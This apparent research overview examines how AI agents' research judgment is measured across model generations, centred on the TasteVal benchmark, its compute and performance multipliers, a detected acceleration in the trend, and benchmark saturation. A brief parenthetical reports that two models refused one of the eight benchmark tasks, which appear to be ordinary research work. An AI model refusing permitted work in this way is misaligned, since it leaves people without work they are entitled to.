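# Tracking the Research Judgment of AI Agents Across Model Generations

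## What is being tracked, and what has to stay the same?

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the skill of deciding what to investigate and which experiments to run, reading the results correctly, and knowing when to continue, stop or change direction. It differs from execution, which is carrying out work whose goal and measure of success someone has already set, such as writing code, debugging it or making a program run faster. Drawing on an expert workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2025 AI companies were already using their own models to help build the next ones, mostly for engineering. To study whether models' research judgment is also improving, evaluators give successive models the same research tasks and compare the scores.

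### One task, two skills

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of research judgment, meaning a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An example task in the paper shows the difference well. An AI agent has to make a small language model as good as possible in nine languages. The agent gets about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of raw web text, with the spam and cookie notices left in, and must pick 500 million to train on. The training program is fixed apart from settings such as the learning rate, and the agent has 40 hours on one graphics processor.

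The score is the model's loss on text that the agent never sees. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token. Each of the nine languages has its own loss, and the final score is the plain average of these losses.

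Every language counts equally, so the obvious first choice is to give each one a ninth of the training budget, about 55.5 million tokens. But the pool holds only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so an equal share means training on the same Zulu text between four and five times. It takes judgment to see that an experiment should test whether some of those tokens would help more in Turkish, and to design a comparison that changes only the Zulu share. If the new mixture wins narrowly, judgment also means asking whether reshuffling the documents would have changed the loss as much. It also means giving up on spam filters if three different ones have failed to help.

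Execution is the work of running those experiments. It includes writing the code that reads the files, counts tokens and assembles the selection, then starting the training and finding out why it crashed at step 900. An agent could do all of this without mistakes and still spend its 40 hours on experiments it could not have learned anything from.

Other authors divide the work in much the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, separate experiment selection, in which they include interpreting results, from experiment implementation. Toner and colleagues divide it by job title, with research scientists forming hypotheses, designing experiments and setting priorities, while research engineers write the code and keep the runs going. The boundary is not always clear. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, include writing and debugging code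 in "designing experiments", although both are execution under the definitions used here. Analysis involves both execution and judgment, since computing nine losses is execution and deciding what they mean is judgment. In their tests, Jaffe and Sherburn enforce the rule that a description of an experiment is complete when a programmer can carry it out without making any research decisions. This makes a decent working boundary, with the work of getting the description to that point counted as judgment.

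### Agents, scaffolds and generations

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that a piece of software runs in a loop: the model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. That software, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the model's tools and memory. Jaffe and Sherburn used a simple scaffold for most of their models. It has a command line with some commands blocked, web search, a tool for fetching pages and a tool for waiting until an experiment finishes. When the record of a long run outgrows what the model can take in at once, the scaffold condenses the history or cuts the oldest part. Another team would have chosen these features differently.

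A model generation is one release in a sequence ordered by release date, such as OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Release dates are public, but any series of public models trails what companies have in house because, as Toner and colleagues note, companies often use a new model for their own research before releasing it. One release can often run at several levels of reasoning effort, so a full description of the model includes that setting.

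A one-off test measures only one agent's level of performance. Suppose an agent brings the nine-language loss down to 3.4, and a year later another team reports that a newer agent placed in the top tenth of a data-science contest. Subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. Subtraction does make sense in a fixed-task series, which consists of successive models' scores on the same tasks under the same conditions. Researchers have to build such a series deliberately, because published results are too varied to supply one. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the literature and found evaluations scattered over tasks, benchmarks and studies that are hard to compare directly.

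### What to hold constant

Evaluators can attribute a score difference to the model only if they keep the same tasks, scaffold, time and compute budgets, grader, and human baseline (the result human specialists reach on the same task).

The tasks include their wording and any information supplied with them. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 4.6 percent of the full problems on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, in the standard setting and 12.3 percent when the testers supplied the scientific background. The scaffold likewise includes any helper that works alongside the model, such as a second agent that writes its code.

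Budgets include the number of attempts as well as hours and hardware. On MLE-bench, which turns 75 data-science competitions into tests for agents, OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough to earn a medal in 16.9 percent of single attempts. When it was allowed eight attempts and needed only one to succeed, the figure rose to 34.1 percent. Comparing the first figure for an old model with the second for a new one would show a doubling caused entirely by the extra attempts.

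Some graders are more consistent over time than others. A fixed script that computes a loss on hidden text will return the same result next year, but expert panels change members, and a language model that grades other models' work may be replaced by a newer version halfway through a series. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a grader's agreement with experts on one property of a piece of work does not validate its scores on another.

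The human baseline matters whenever a score is expressed as a multiple of expert performance. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, bases its human baseline on 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Its 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, rather than the result of one person working for 32 hours. This method is defensible, but a later evaluator who instead had one expert work for four days would change the baseline, perhaps by a lot.

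Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their scores hold only for a particular set of tasks, compute budget, coding agent and level of expert skill. They say that changing any of these can alter the speed of the trend as well as the individual scores, so the choice of conditions matters even when every model is tested under the same ones. For example, a longer compute budget helps models that still find improvements late in a run. If newer models are the ones that do this, the longer budget makes the trend steeper. Scores also vary by chance when the conditions are fixed, because the same agent on the same task will end at a different loss each time. Evaluators therefore need several runs per model before they can interpret a small difference.

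*Scaffold drift*, one of three standing threats to a series, is change in the scaffold between one model's test and the next. The difference in scores then reflects both the model and the scaffold, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

*Contamination* occurs when a model has seen a task, its solution or a close variant, either in training or by looking it up during the test. Realistic tasks are especially prone to contamination because, as Toner and colleagues point out, the real research environments worth copying are either company secrets or public, and public ones may end up in training data.

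A task set is *saturated* when it can no longer separate the best models because they score at or near its ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the familiar kind of benchmark, made up of text-only, easily graded tasks that experts can finish in several hours, is obsolete.

### Why the rate of improvement matters

The main users of these measurements are people who forecast how quickly AI could take over AI research. Their forecasts depend heavily on the AI's research judgment, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in April 2025. An AI that sped up the coding part of research a hundredfold would speed up research as a whole far less, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next. They guessed that research overall would go 5 times faster. For an AI that could also match the best human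 researchers, including in judgment, they guessed 25 times. They gave a 15 percent chance that the first AI to reach the coding speedup would already match the best researchers. Otherwise, they estimated that closing the gap would take about four years of unaided human work, with a range from 1.5 to 10. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

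The successor forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), treats research taste as the value a project gets out of each experiment. It considers what would happen after full automation if taste kept improving while computing power and coding ability stayed the same. Uplift is the speed-up that AI gives to research, and b is the time one doubling of uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, the next two take 0.7 and 0.49 years, and any number of doublings would fit within 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, years, though physical limits would apply at some point. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 1.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the fifth alone takes about two years.

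Both values come from real forecasts. The April 2025 model implied a b of roughly 0.7. In the December model, the median was 1.2, and 38 percent of simulations came out below 1. The forecasters attribute most of the difference to one input, which is how quickly AI systems improve at research taste as effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows. This input therefore had the most influence on whether the forecast was explosive or fizzled out, yet they inferred it from how fast AI had passed through the human range on metrics of other skills. They say that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Jaffe and Sherburn, who have since replaced the estimate with a measured rate, describe the taste parameters of earlier forecasts as set by expert judgment.

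Even a good measurement might not end the argument. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one camp expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, the other expected an early plateau, and each could explain away most new evidence. Someone who expects a plateau can accept that AI is automating more and more tasks but reply that those tasks are unusually easy to specify and check. This is a reasonable answer to a rising score on coding tests, but a weaker one to a rising score on judgment.

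### The case for scoring judgment separately

Most tests of research agents assign a task and score the final product. Jaffe and Sherburn object that such end-to-end benchmarks "entangle taste with implementation". Two agents could finish the nine-language task with the same loss even if one had a good idea about Zulu but lost ten hours to bugs, while the other had no notable ideas but wrote fast, clean code and tried forty mixtures. If next year's model scored better, there would be no way to tell from the score which skill had improved, which makes it nearly useless to a forecaster who needs a separate rate for each. Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper argues for measuring the two separately, and Jaffe and Sherburn cite it for their definition of taste.

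Existing benchmarks also cover some research tasks much more than others. Toner and colleagues divide the tasks of AI research into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Chan and colleagues made a similar observation in March, and in August *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, still found that benchmarks were most concentrated on the execution of machine-learning engineering. This is because engineering tasks can be scored mechanically, for example by results on held-out data or rank in a competition, and nothing similar exists for how interesting or novel an idea is.

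Whether an agent's code runs is a poor substitute for the missing scores. Zhang and colleagues report that on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one Claude configuration produced programs that ran in 92.2 percent of cases but solved the task in only 32.4 percent, even counting the best of three attempts. Some of that gap will come from faulty code rather than faulty choices. BLADE, another benchmark in their survey, tests the choices directly by comparing an agent's variables, data transformations and statistical models with those that experts would defend. There too, an analysis could run without trouble and still match few of the experts' combinations.

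Scoring judgment is harder than isolating it. Opinions are easy to collect, but they can differ from results. In MLRC-Bench, where agents propose and build new machine-learning methods, ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with how well it worked. The raters may still have been right about novelty, since a novel method isn't necessarily effective. Timing also matters, because a model might improve at judging at one stage of an experiment but not at another. *SoundnessBench* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether the judgment comes before an experiment, during it or after the results are in.

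The alternative to opinions is to carry out the agent's choices and score the results. Differences in execution will then affect the scores unless the same programmer, human or machine, writes the code for every model in the series. The drawback is that an agent that never sees the code has only a partial view of what happened in the experiment and may judge worse as a result. Jaffe and Sherburn raise this concern about their own design and test it.

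## What did the longest series on fixed research tasks find?

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, published in October 2026, is the longest fixed-task series on research judgment. It covers models from OpenAI's GPT-4 (June 2023) to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (September 2026). Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Opus 5.5 needs less than half the computing time of the best human experts to reach the same results. Frontier models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results in the same runs had been doubling only about every fifteen months.

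Every task supplies the research problem, so TasteVal doesn't test whether an agent could have found a problem worth working on.

### Dividing the work between two agents

Each task consists of instructions, a scoring script, and data split into training, validation and test sets. The agent under evaluation, which Jaffe and Sherburn call the Researcher, can read the instructions and the training and validation sets. It describes an experiment in ordinary language. A second agent, the Coder, turns the description into code, runs it on one H100 (an Nvidia processor for AI work) and writes a report. The Researcher reads the report and sends the next description. It can watch the training curves during an experiment and cancel it at any point, but it never sees the code.

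The Coder is Opus 4.8 in every run, working in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, so even GPT-4, a 2023 model, was paired with a Coder from 2026. The human experts directed the same Coder, and nobody told it whether a description came from a person or a model. Differences in scores should therefore come from the descriptions and from how the Researcher interpreted the reports.

That holds only if the Coder contributes no judgment of its own, so two more language models check the messages between it and the Researcher, one in each direction. The experiment monitor reads every description before the Coder does. It rejects descriptions that dictate code or file layout, that would reveal test data, or that are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Without this check, a weak Researcher could write "find a good data mixture" and be credited with the mixture Opus 4.8 chose.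 The monitor made the same decisions as Jaffe and Sherburn on all 30 descriptions they checked from preliminary runs. The report monitor reads the Coder's reports and returns any that contain test scores, interpretations of the results or suggestions for further experiments.

The nine-language task described earlier shows how the Researcher and the Coder work together. Jaffe and Sherburn built it but left it out of the benchmark, which is why they could publish it. In the sample exchange, the Researcher's first experiment is the equal split between languages. The Researcher specifies whole documents, taken in file order, and default training settings. If a language's pool is smaller than its share, as with Zulu and Basque, the Coder is to go through the pool again until the share is full. The Researcher also asks for the loss in each language and how many times each text was repeated.

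The monitor passes this description. The Coder then trains the model, scores it on both the validation and test sets, and reports only the validation results. The Researcher decides how to interpret a poor Zulu loss. The task's rules also forbid some shortcuts. For instance, the Researcher may use other language models to rank the documents in the pool, but may not use them to write or translate any.

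### Tasks, budgets and human experts

The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote from scratch and keep private to prevent contamination. The tasks cover text and images, and include choosing training data, training language models, adapting trained ones, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build. Before any expert attempted a task, someone tried to cheat its scoring and then to solve it honestly.

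Two of the design criteria matter especially for a series. The best achievable score must be far above what experts reach, which delays saturation. Experts must also be able to beat a naive solution by a wide margin within the budget, or there would be nothing to compare a model with.

A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only time when the processor is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using them up. Only 1.3 percent of model runs reach the 120-hour limit. The Researcher has to use the whole compute budget and can run only one experiment at a time. Each model gets six runs on each task. The result of a run is the test score of the submission the Researcher marks as official, or of the submission with the best validation score if it marks none.

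Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts with research experience related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before seeing the task, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field and writing a short review. They then worked under the same budgets as the models, with no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

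Each task was attempted by at least two experts, and by three on average. The expert baseline is a demanding standard because it takes the best expert attempt on each task, while a model's score averages all six of its runs. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5.

### Two ways to score a run

The *compute multiplier* is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert finishes with a score after 40 hours and the model first reaches that score after 20, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x.

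Two runs seldom end on the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. It counts the weaker run's whole time budget and the stronger run's hours until it first reached that score. If a model finishes 40 hours with a score that the expert first reached after 5, the model's multiplier is 5/40, or 0.125.

Jaffe and Sherburn next average a model's results over its runs on each task, then over the tasks. They use geometric means, so a result of 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average to 1x. Direct comparison with the experts is uninformative for models far above or below their level, so Jaffe and Sherburn link those models to the experts through intermediate reference models.

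A multiplier of 2x means half the time on the same hardware, which is different from the same time on half the hardware. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments per round. Still, the unit is convenient for forecasters because they can model better judgment in the same way as additional computing time. This convenience is partly intended, since Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose forecasts depend on such a number, supported the evaluation's design.

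The *performance multiplier* ignores how long anything took. It rescales the final test score so that a deliberately naive solution counts 0 and the expert baseline counts 1:

s = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

As an invented example, suppose the naive solution to a task has a loss of 4.0 and the expert reduces it to 3.5. A model that reaches 3.4 has reduced the loss by 0.6, compared with the expert's 0.5, so its performance multiplier is 1.2x. Jaffe and Sherburn take the arithmetic mean of a model's runs on each task, counting any run worse than the naive solution as 0, and then the geometric mean across tasks.

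### Scores from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5

The table gives a selection of the results, sorted by compute multiplier, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
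| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 (0.12–0.37) | 0.60 (0.36–0.84) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

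The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold over the series. At the low end, o1's 0.07 means that the experts would have needed about 7 percent of its budget, or just under three hours, to match what it had after 40. Four models score above the experts, but in the standard setup Opus 5.5 is the only one whose whole interval lies above 1. (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and rescoring every model on the other seven barely changes either result.)

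The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Jaffe and Sherburn computed the intervals by redrawing the eight tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then redrawing the runs within each task, and doing this 1,000 times. A draw that includes a favorable task twice raises most models together, so the overlap between two models' intervals makes their order look less certain than it is. This shared shift is also why Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's score.

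GPT-5.4 scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.2, on both measures. GPT-5.2's compute multiplier was more than double that of either GPT-5 or Opus 4.5, the strongest earlier models in the series.

### Testing for a change of pace

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. A single line fits the compute multipliers poorly. Models from the middle of the period fall below it, and models from both ends fall above it. Slow growth followed by fast growth would produce this pattern.

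To test whether the pace had changed, Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate lines before and after each release date that had at least three models on each side. For each date they computed an F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one, adjusted for the second line's extra parameters. It peaked at 26.5 for 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. The share of variation explained rose from 82 percent with one line to 96 percent with two.

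Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a large F more likely by chance. To account for this, Jaffe and Sherburn generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and ran the same search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced a peak F as high. A break of some kind is therefore well supported, but its date is less certain. When they resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48 percent of draws and on GPT-5.4 in 20 percent.

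Before the break, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, with a 95 percent interval from 6.6 to 54. After it, the doubling time was 3.0 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0. The earlier figure is much the weaker of the two. It depends on six models spread over two and a half years, while eleven models from a little over nine months determine the later one. (Three others, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, were behind the frontier when they came out, and Jaffe and Sherburn left them out of the fit.)

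The later trend may look slightly steeper than it should because Jaffe and Sherburn ran GPT-5.2 at "high" but every other reasoning model at its highest available setting. GPT-5.2 is the first point after the break, and that point is too low if a higher setting would have improved its score.

A general speed-up in AI progress starting in December 2025 can't explain most of the break. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by replacing each model's release date with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. The break appeared at the same model. Before it, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and afterwards with every 4.6. For the same gain in general ability, the newer models therefore gained over three times as many doublings on these research tasks.

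The evidence for a break was weaker for the performance multiplier. Its F-statistic also peaked at GPT-5.2, but only at 7.2, and about 12 percent of artificial series without a break would have a peak at least that high. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore fitted a single trend for the whole period, with a doubling time of 14.6 months and an interval from 8.4 to 29.8. This result is weak evidence that no break occurred, since the test could easily miss a modest change of pace in such a noisy series.

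### Why the same runs give two speeds

Most of the difference comes from diminishing returns. An hour of computing time improves the score much less late in a run than early on, so even a slight lead in the final score can correspond to many hours.

An invented example makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose that on some task every doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score, for experts and models alike. An expert who ends at 1.0 after 40 hours was then at 0.9 after 20 hours, at 0.8 after 10 and at 0.7 after 5. Models with different final scores would get these compute multipliers:

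| Model's score after 40 hours | Expert's hours / model's hours | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 / 40 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 10 / 40 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 / 40 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 / 40 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 40 / 20 | 2 |

From the first row to the last, the final score rises 1.6-fold and the compute multiplier rises 16-fold. If doubling the compute adds k points to the score, a model that finishes d points above the expert has a compute multiplier of 2^(d/k). A flatter curve means a smaller k, so the same gain in score raises the multiplier more.

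The actual results fit this account. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 8.2-fold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14. Opus 5.5 was released on 22 September 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), about 9.4 months after GPT-5.2. Over that period, the fitted doubling times of 3.0 months for compute and 14.6 months for performance imply rises of 8.7-fold and 1.6-fold, close to the actual ones. The 0.44-point rise in the performance multiplier corresponded to about three doublings of the compute multiplier, or roughly one doubling for every 0.14 points. These are averages over very different tasks, so individual runs may not have followed this curve.

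Diminishing returns explain why the compute multiplier grows faster than the performance multiplier, but they don't by themselves explain why only the compute multiplier seems to have accelerated. The choice of scale is part of the reason, because a doubling time measures growth in percentages. The performance multiplier rose 3.2-fold in the 30 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and 1.6-fold in the 9.4 months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. Its doubling time therefore changed only mildly, from about 18 months to about 13. In points, however, the gains were 0.48 and 0.44, so the pace roughly tripled. The compute multiplier behaves like an exponential of the points, so its growth rate follows the pace in points. This is rough arithmetic on three models with wide intervals, but it suggests that Jaffe and Sherburn's statement that final scores show "no acceleration" depends on measuring them in percentages.

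Percentages are also a questionable unit for this score, because they depend on which naive solution the designers set as zero. In the invented task with a naive loss of 4.0 and an expert loss of 3.5, models with losses of 3.65 and 3.43 have performance multipliers of 0.70 and 1.14, a 1.6-fold difference. If the designers had picked a worse naive solution, with a loss of 4.25, the same two models would have scored 0.80 and 1.09, a 1.4-fold difference. The compute multiplier avoids this problem because it depends only on when each run first reached a given score.

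The compute multiplier also has a weakness, because a trivial improvement in the result can double it on a task where the curve is almost flat after 20 hours. It is the better guide to how much experimental time a model would save, so a forecaster who wants to know how quickly research would go on a fixed amount of hardware has reason to prefer it. The performance multiplier is the better guide to how much the final product would improve, which matters more to someone deciding whether to replace a finished model with a better one.

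The invented example also assumed that experts and models have curves of the same shape. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, thinks the shapes differ on most current tasks. In a note on metrics of ability, it generally draws agents' scores as leveling off more sharply with spending than people's do, though it says this could change. If that were true of TasteVal, a model's advantage over the experts would shrink as the budget grew, and a multiplier measured at 40 hours would make the model look better than one measured at 400.

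### Other budgets and other fits

Jaffe and Sherburn checked part of this by cutting all the runs short, at budgets from 5 hours upwards, and recalculating the results. The best models' advantage hardly depended on the cutoff. From 10 hours onwards, Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x and Fable 5.1 between 1.6x and 2.0x. The order of the models also barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the 5-hour and 40-hour results and at least 0.97 from 10 hours. Nobody ran budgets above 40 hours, so those are harder to judge. Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear sign in the score curves that the experts would have overtaken the models with more time, though the human results vary a great deal. METR's curves could still be accurate for money even if processor hours behave differently, because they describe spending in general, which can include a person's salary or a model's tokens.

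The budget did affect the speed of the trend. With shorter budgets, the compute multiplier's doubling time since the break became longer, although at budgets of 10 hours or more it stayed within the original interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The performance multiplier's doubling time instead fell from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 11.6 at 10 hours and 10.5 at 5 hours. The gap between the two speeds is therefore partly due to the 40-hour budget, and a benchmark with short runs would have shown a smaller gap.

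Changing the statistical method made less difference. The checks included:

- comparing every model directly with the experts, without reference models in between;
- changing the range of scores in which a reference model counts as reliable;
- leaving out the two newest models;
- requiring the lines before and after the break to meet.

The median doubling time after the break was between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every case. The search found a significant break in at least 91 percent of the redrawn samples, except when the two newest models were left out, which lowered the share to 82 percent. So the acceleration doesn't depend on Opus 5.5 alone. For the performance multiplier, the median doubling time stayed between 11.9 and 14.7 months.

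These checks show that the three-month figure doesn't depend on a single fitting method or model. But they all reuse the same eight tasks, so they can't show that eight other tasks would have produced it. On these tasks, scoring typically takes under 10 minutes and has little noise, every experiment fits on one processor, and the validation set comes from the same source as the test set. Much of the research at AI companies has none of these advantages, so Jaffe and Sherburn think their tasks may overstate how good the models are.

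Jaffe and Sherburn found that progress had come mostly from better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, so the trend might slow if further gains require new ideas. But they also think models are probably improving faster at running many experiments in parallel than one after another, in which case the serial measure understates the pace of progress.

### How models and experts worked

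The older models mostly failed to build on their first result. A model such as o1 would get one valid submission and then spend much of the remaining budget tuning settings such as the learning rate. Newer models more often kept finding improvements. The test score of the selected submission still improved after the first 30 hours of computing time in 21 percent of GPT-5's runs, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's. This helps explain why a longer budget makes the compute multiplier's trend steeper.

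Experts still handled chance variation better. In the strongest human attempts among the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score changed when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If two runs of the same recipe differ by 0.02 in loss, a change that appears to lower the loss by 0.01 may have done nothing, and a researcher who keeps it could design the next experiments around an effect that isn't there.

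Yet Fable 5.1 scored 1.72x. One possible reason is that this habit doesn't lower scores much on these tasks, because their scoring has little noise. Another is that a model can make up for some wasted experiments by choosing better ones elsewhere. Either way, a model can score above the expert baseline overall and still be clearly weak in one part of research judgment. This weakness would probably do more harm in a field with noisier results.

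People usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. On the same budget, the best human runs had about 49 proposed experiments each, and the best runs by Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had about 24. Bundling reduces waiting, but the Researcher has to commit to the later runs before seeing the results of the earlier ones. Fable 5.1 rarely gave up on an idea partway through, and typically canceled an experiment only because of a bug. It canceled an average of 0.6 experiments per run, compared with 5.4 in the human runs.

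The human experts also monitored the Coder more closely than the models did. TasteVal lets a Researcher ask another language model about the Coder's progress, since hours can pass with nothing to see and a slow experiment looks the same as a stuck one. All 24 experts used this feature, asking a median of 28 questions per run. Models used it in 69 percent of their runs, asking a median of 4 questions in those runs.

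Some of the experts' habits may reflect trouble with an unfamiliar way of working. The experiment monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, compared with about 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the rejections were for leaving out necessary details. Researchers who usually write their own code may not be used to spelling out every decision in advance. They got better at it, and the rate of rejections was 69 percent lower in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10. Rejected descriptions use none of the compute budget, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't take them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. The rejections could still have used up some of the experts' attention and patience, which the compute multiplier doesn't measure.

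### Models released since

TasteVal's results don't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer models that top the Epoch Capabilities Index according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In late November, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) still relied on the October figures. It describes the three-month doubling as growth in AI's ability to "self-direct research", which is broader than what Jaffe and Sherburn tested, because every TasteVal run starts from a problem that someone else has chosen.

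New scores would provide a first test of the trend on models not used to fit it. Starting from Opus 5.5's 2.30x, a doubling time of 3.0 months implies about 3.7x for a frontier model released two months later. The ends of the doubling time's interval, 5.0 and 1.7 months, imply about 3.0x and 5.2x. Opus 5.5's own interval runs from 1.15x to 4.37x, so it will probably take several releases to tell whether the pace has held.

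## How can one scale cover weak early models and models that beat experts?

Any test separates models only within a limited range of ability. On a set of 100 week-long research projects, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would probably both score zero, even though GPT-4 is clearly better. This is called a floor effect. On a set of 100 short coding exercises, the best models of 2026 would all score close to 100, which is called saturation. A series that runs from GPT-4 to models that beat experts can have both problems, because the same tasks have to separate models at both ends.

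A floor can also distort scores without producing ties. TasteVal's performance multiplier is a geometric mean over tasks, so a single zero would make a model's whole score zero. To prevent this, Jaffe and Sherburn enter 0.01 for any task on which none of the model's runs beat the naive solution. A model that scores 0.5 on seven tasks and fails the eighth gets 0.31 overall, but it would get 0.23 if they entered 0.001 instead. The constant doesn't affect the score of a model that beats the naive solution on every task. An arbitrary choice can therefore change the slope of a trend by shifting the scores of early models but not recent ones.

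### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks for language models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but still well short of that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still score higher.

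They combine the scores into an index S between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the amount by which that gap would typically vary by chance:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here n is the number of test questions. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n to limit the influence of a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions. In an invented example, the best model scores 90 percent on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 87 percent. SE is then about 0.10, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

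That count depends a good deal on dividing by √n. Dividing by n instead would lower the invented benchmark's index from 0.92 to 0.17, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change to the real data, the benchmarks' ranking changed little (correlation 0.92), but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also can't be used to check the second condition, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models clustered at 30 percent would get a high value, although Akhtar and colleagues say that such a cluster doesn't mean the task is solved.

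The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9 percent among those released in the previous two years to 54.5 percent among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the recorded properties. The other was the number of test questions, and benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Part of that effect comes from how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index for any given gap between models.

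Hiding the test data made no measurable difference. Only eight of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is plausible. Secrecy prevents models from learning the answers in advance, but they can still become good enough to work them out. The same applies to TasteVal's private tasks. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to stay difficult for longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of curation and age.

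They also found no advantage for benchmarks with open-ended answers, by which they mean answers that the model writes instead of choosing from a list. A written answer can still be either right or wrong, in which case the score cannot exceed 100 percent.

### Measuring tasks in human time

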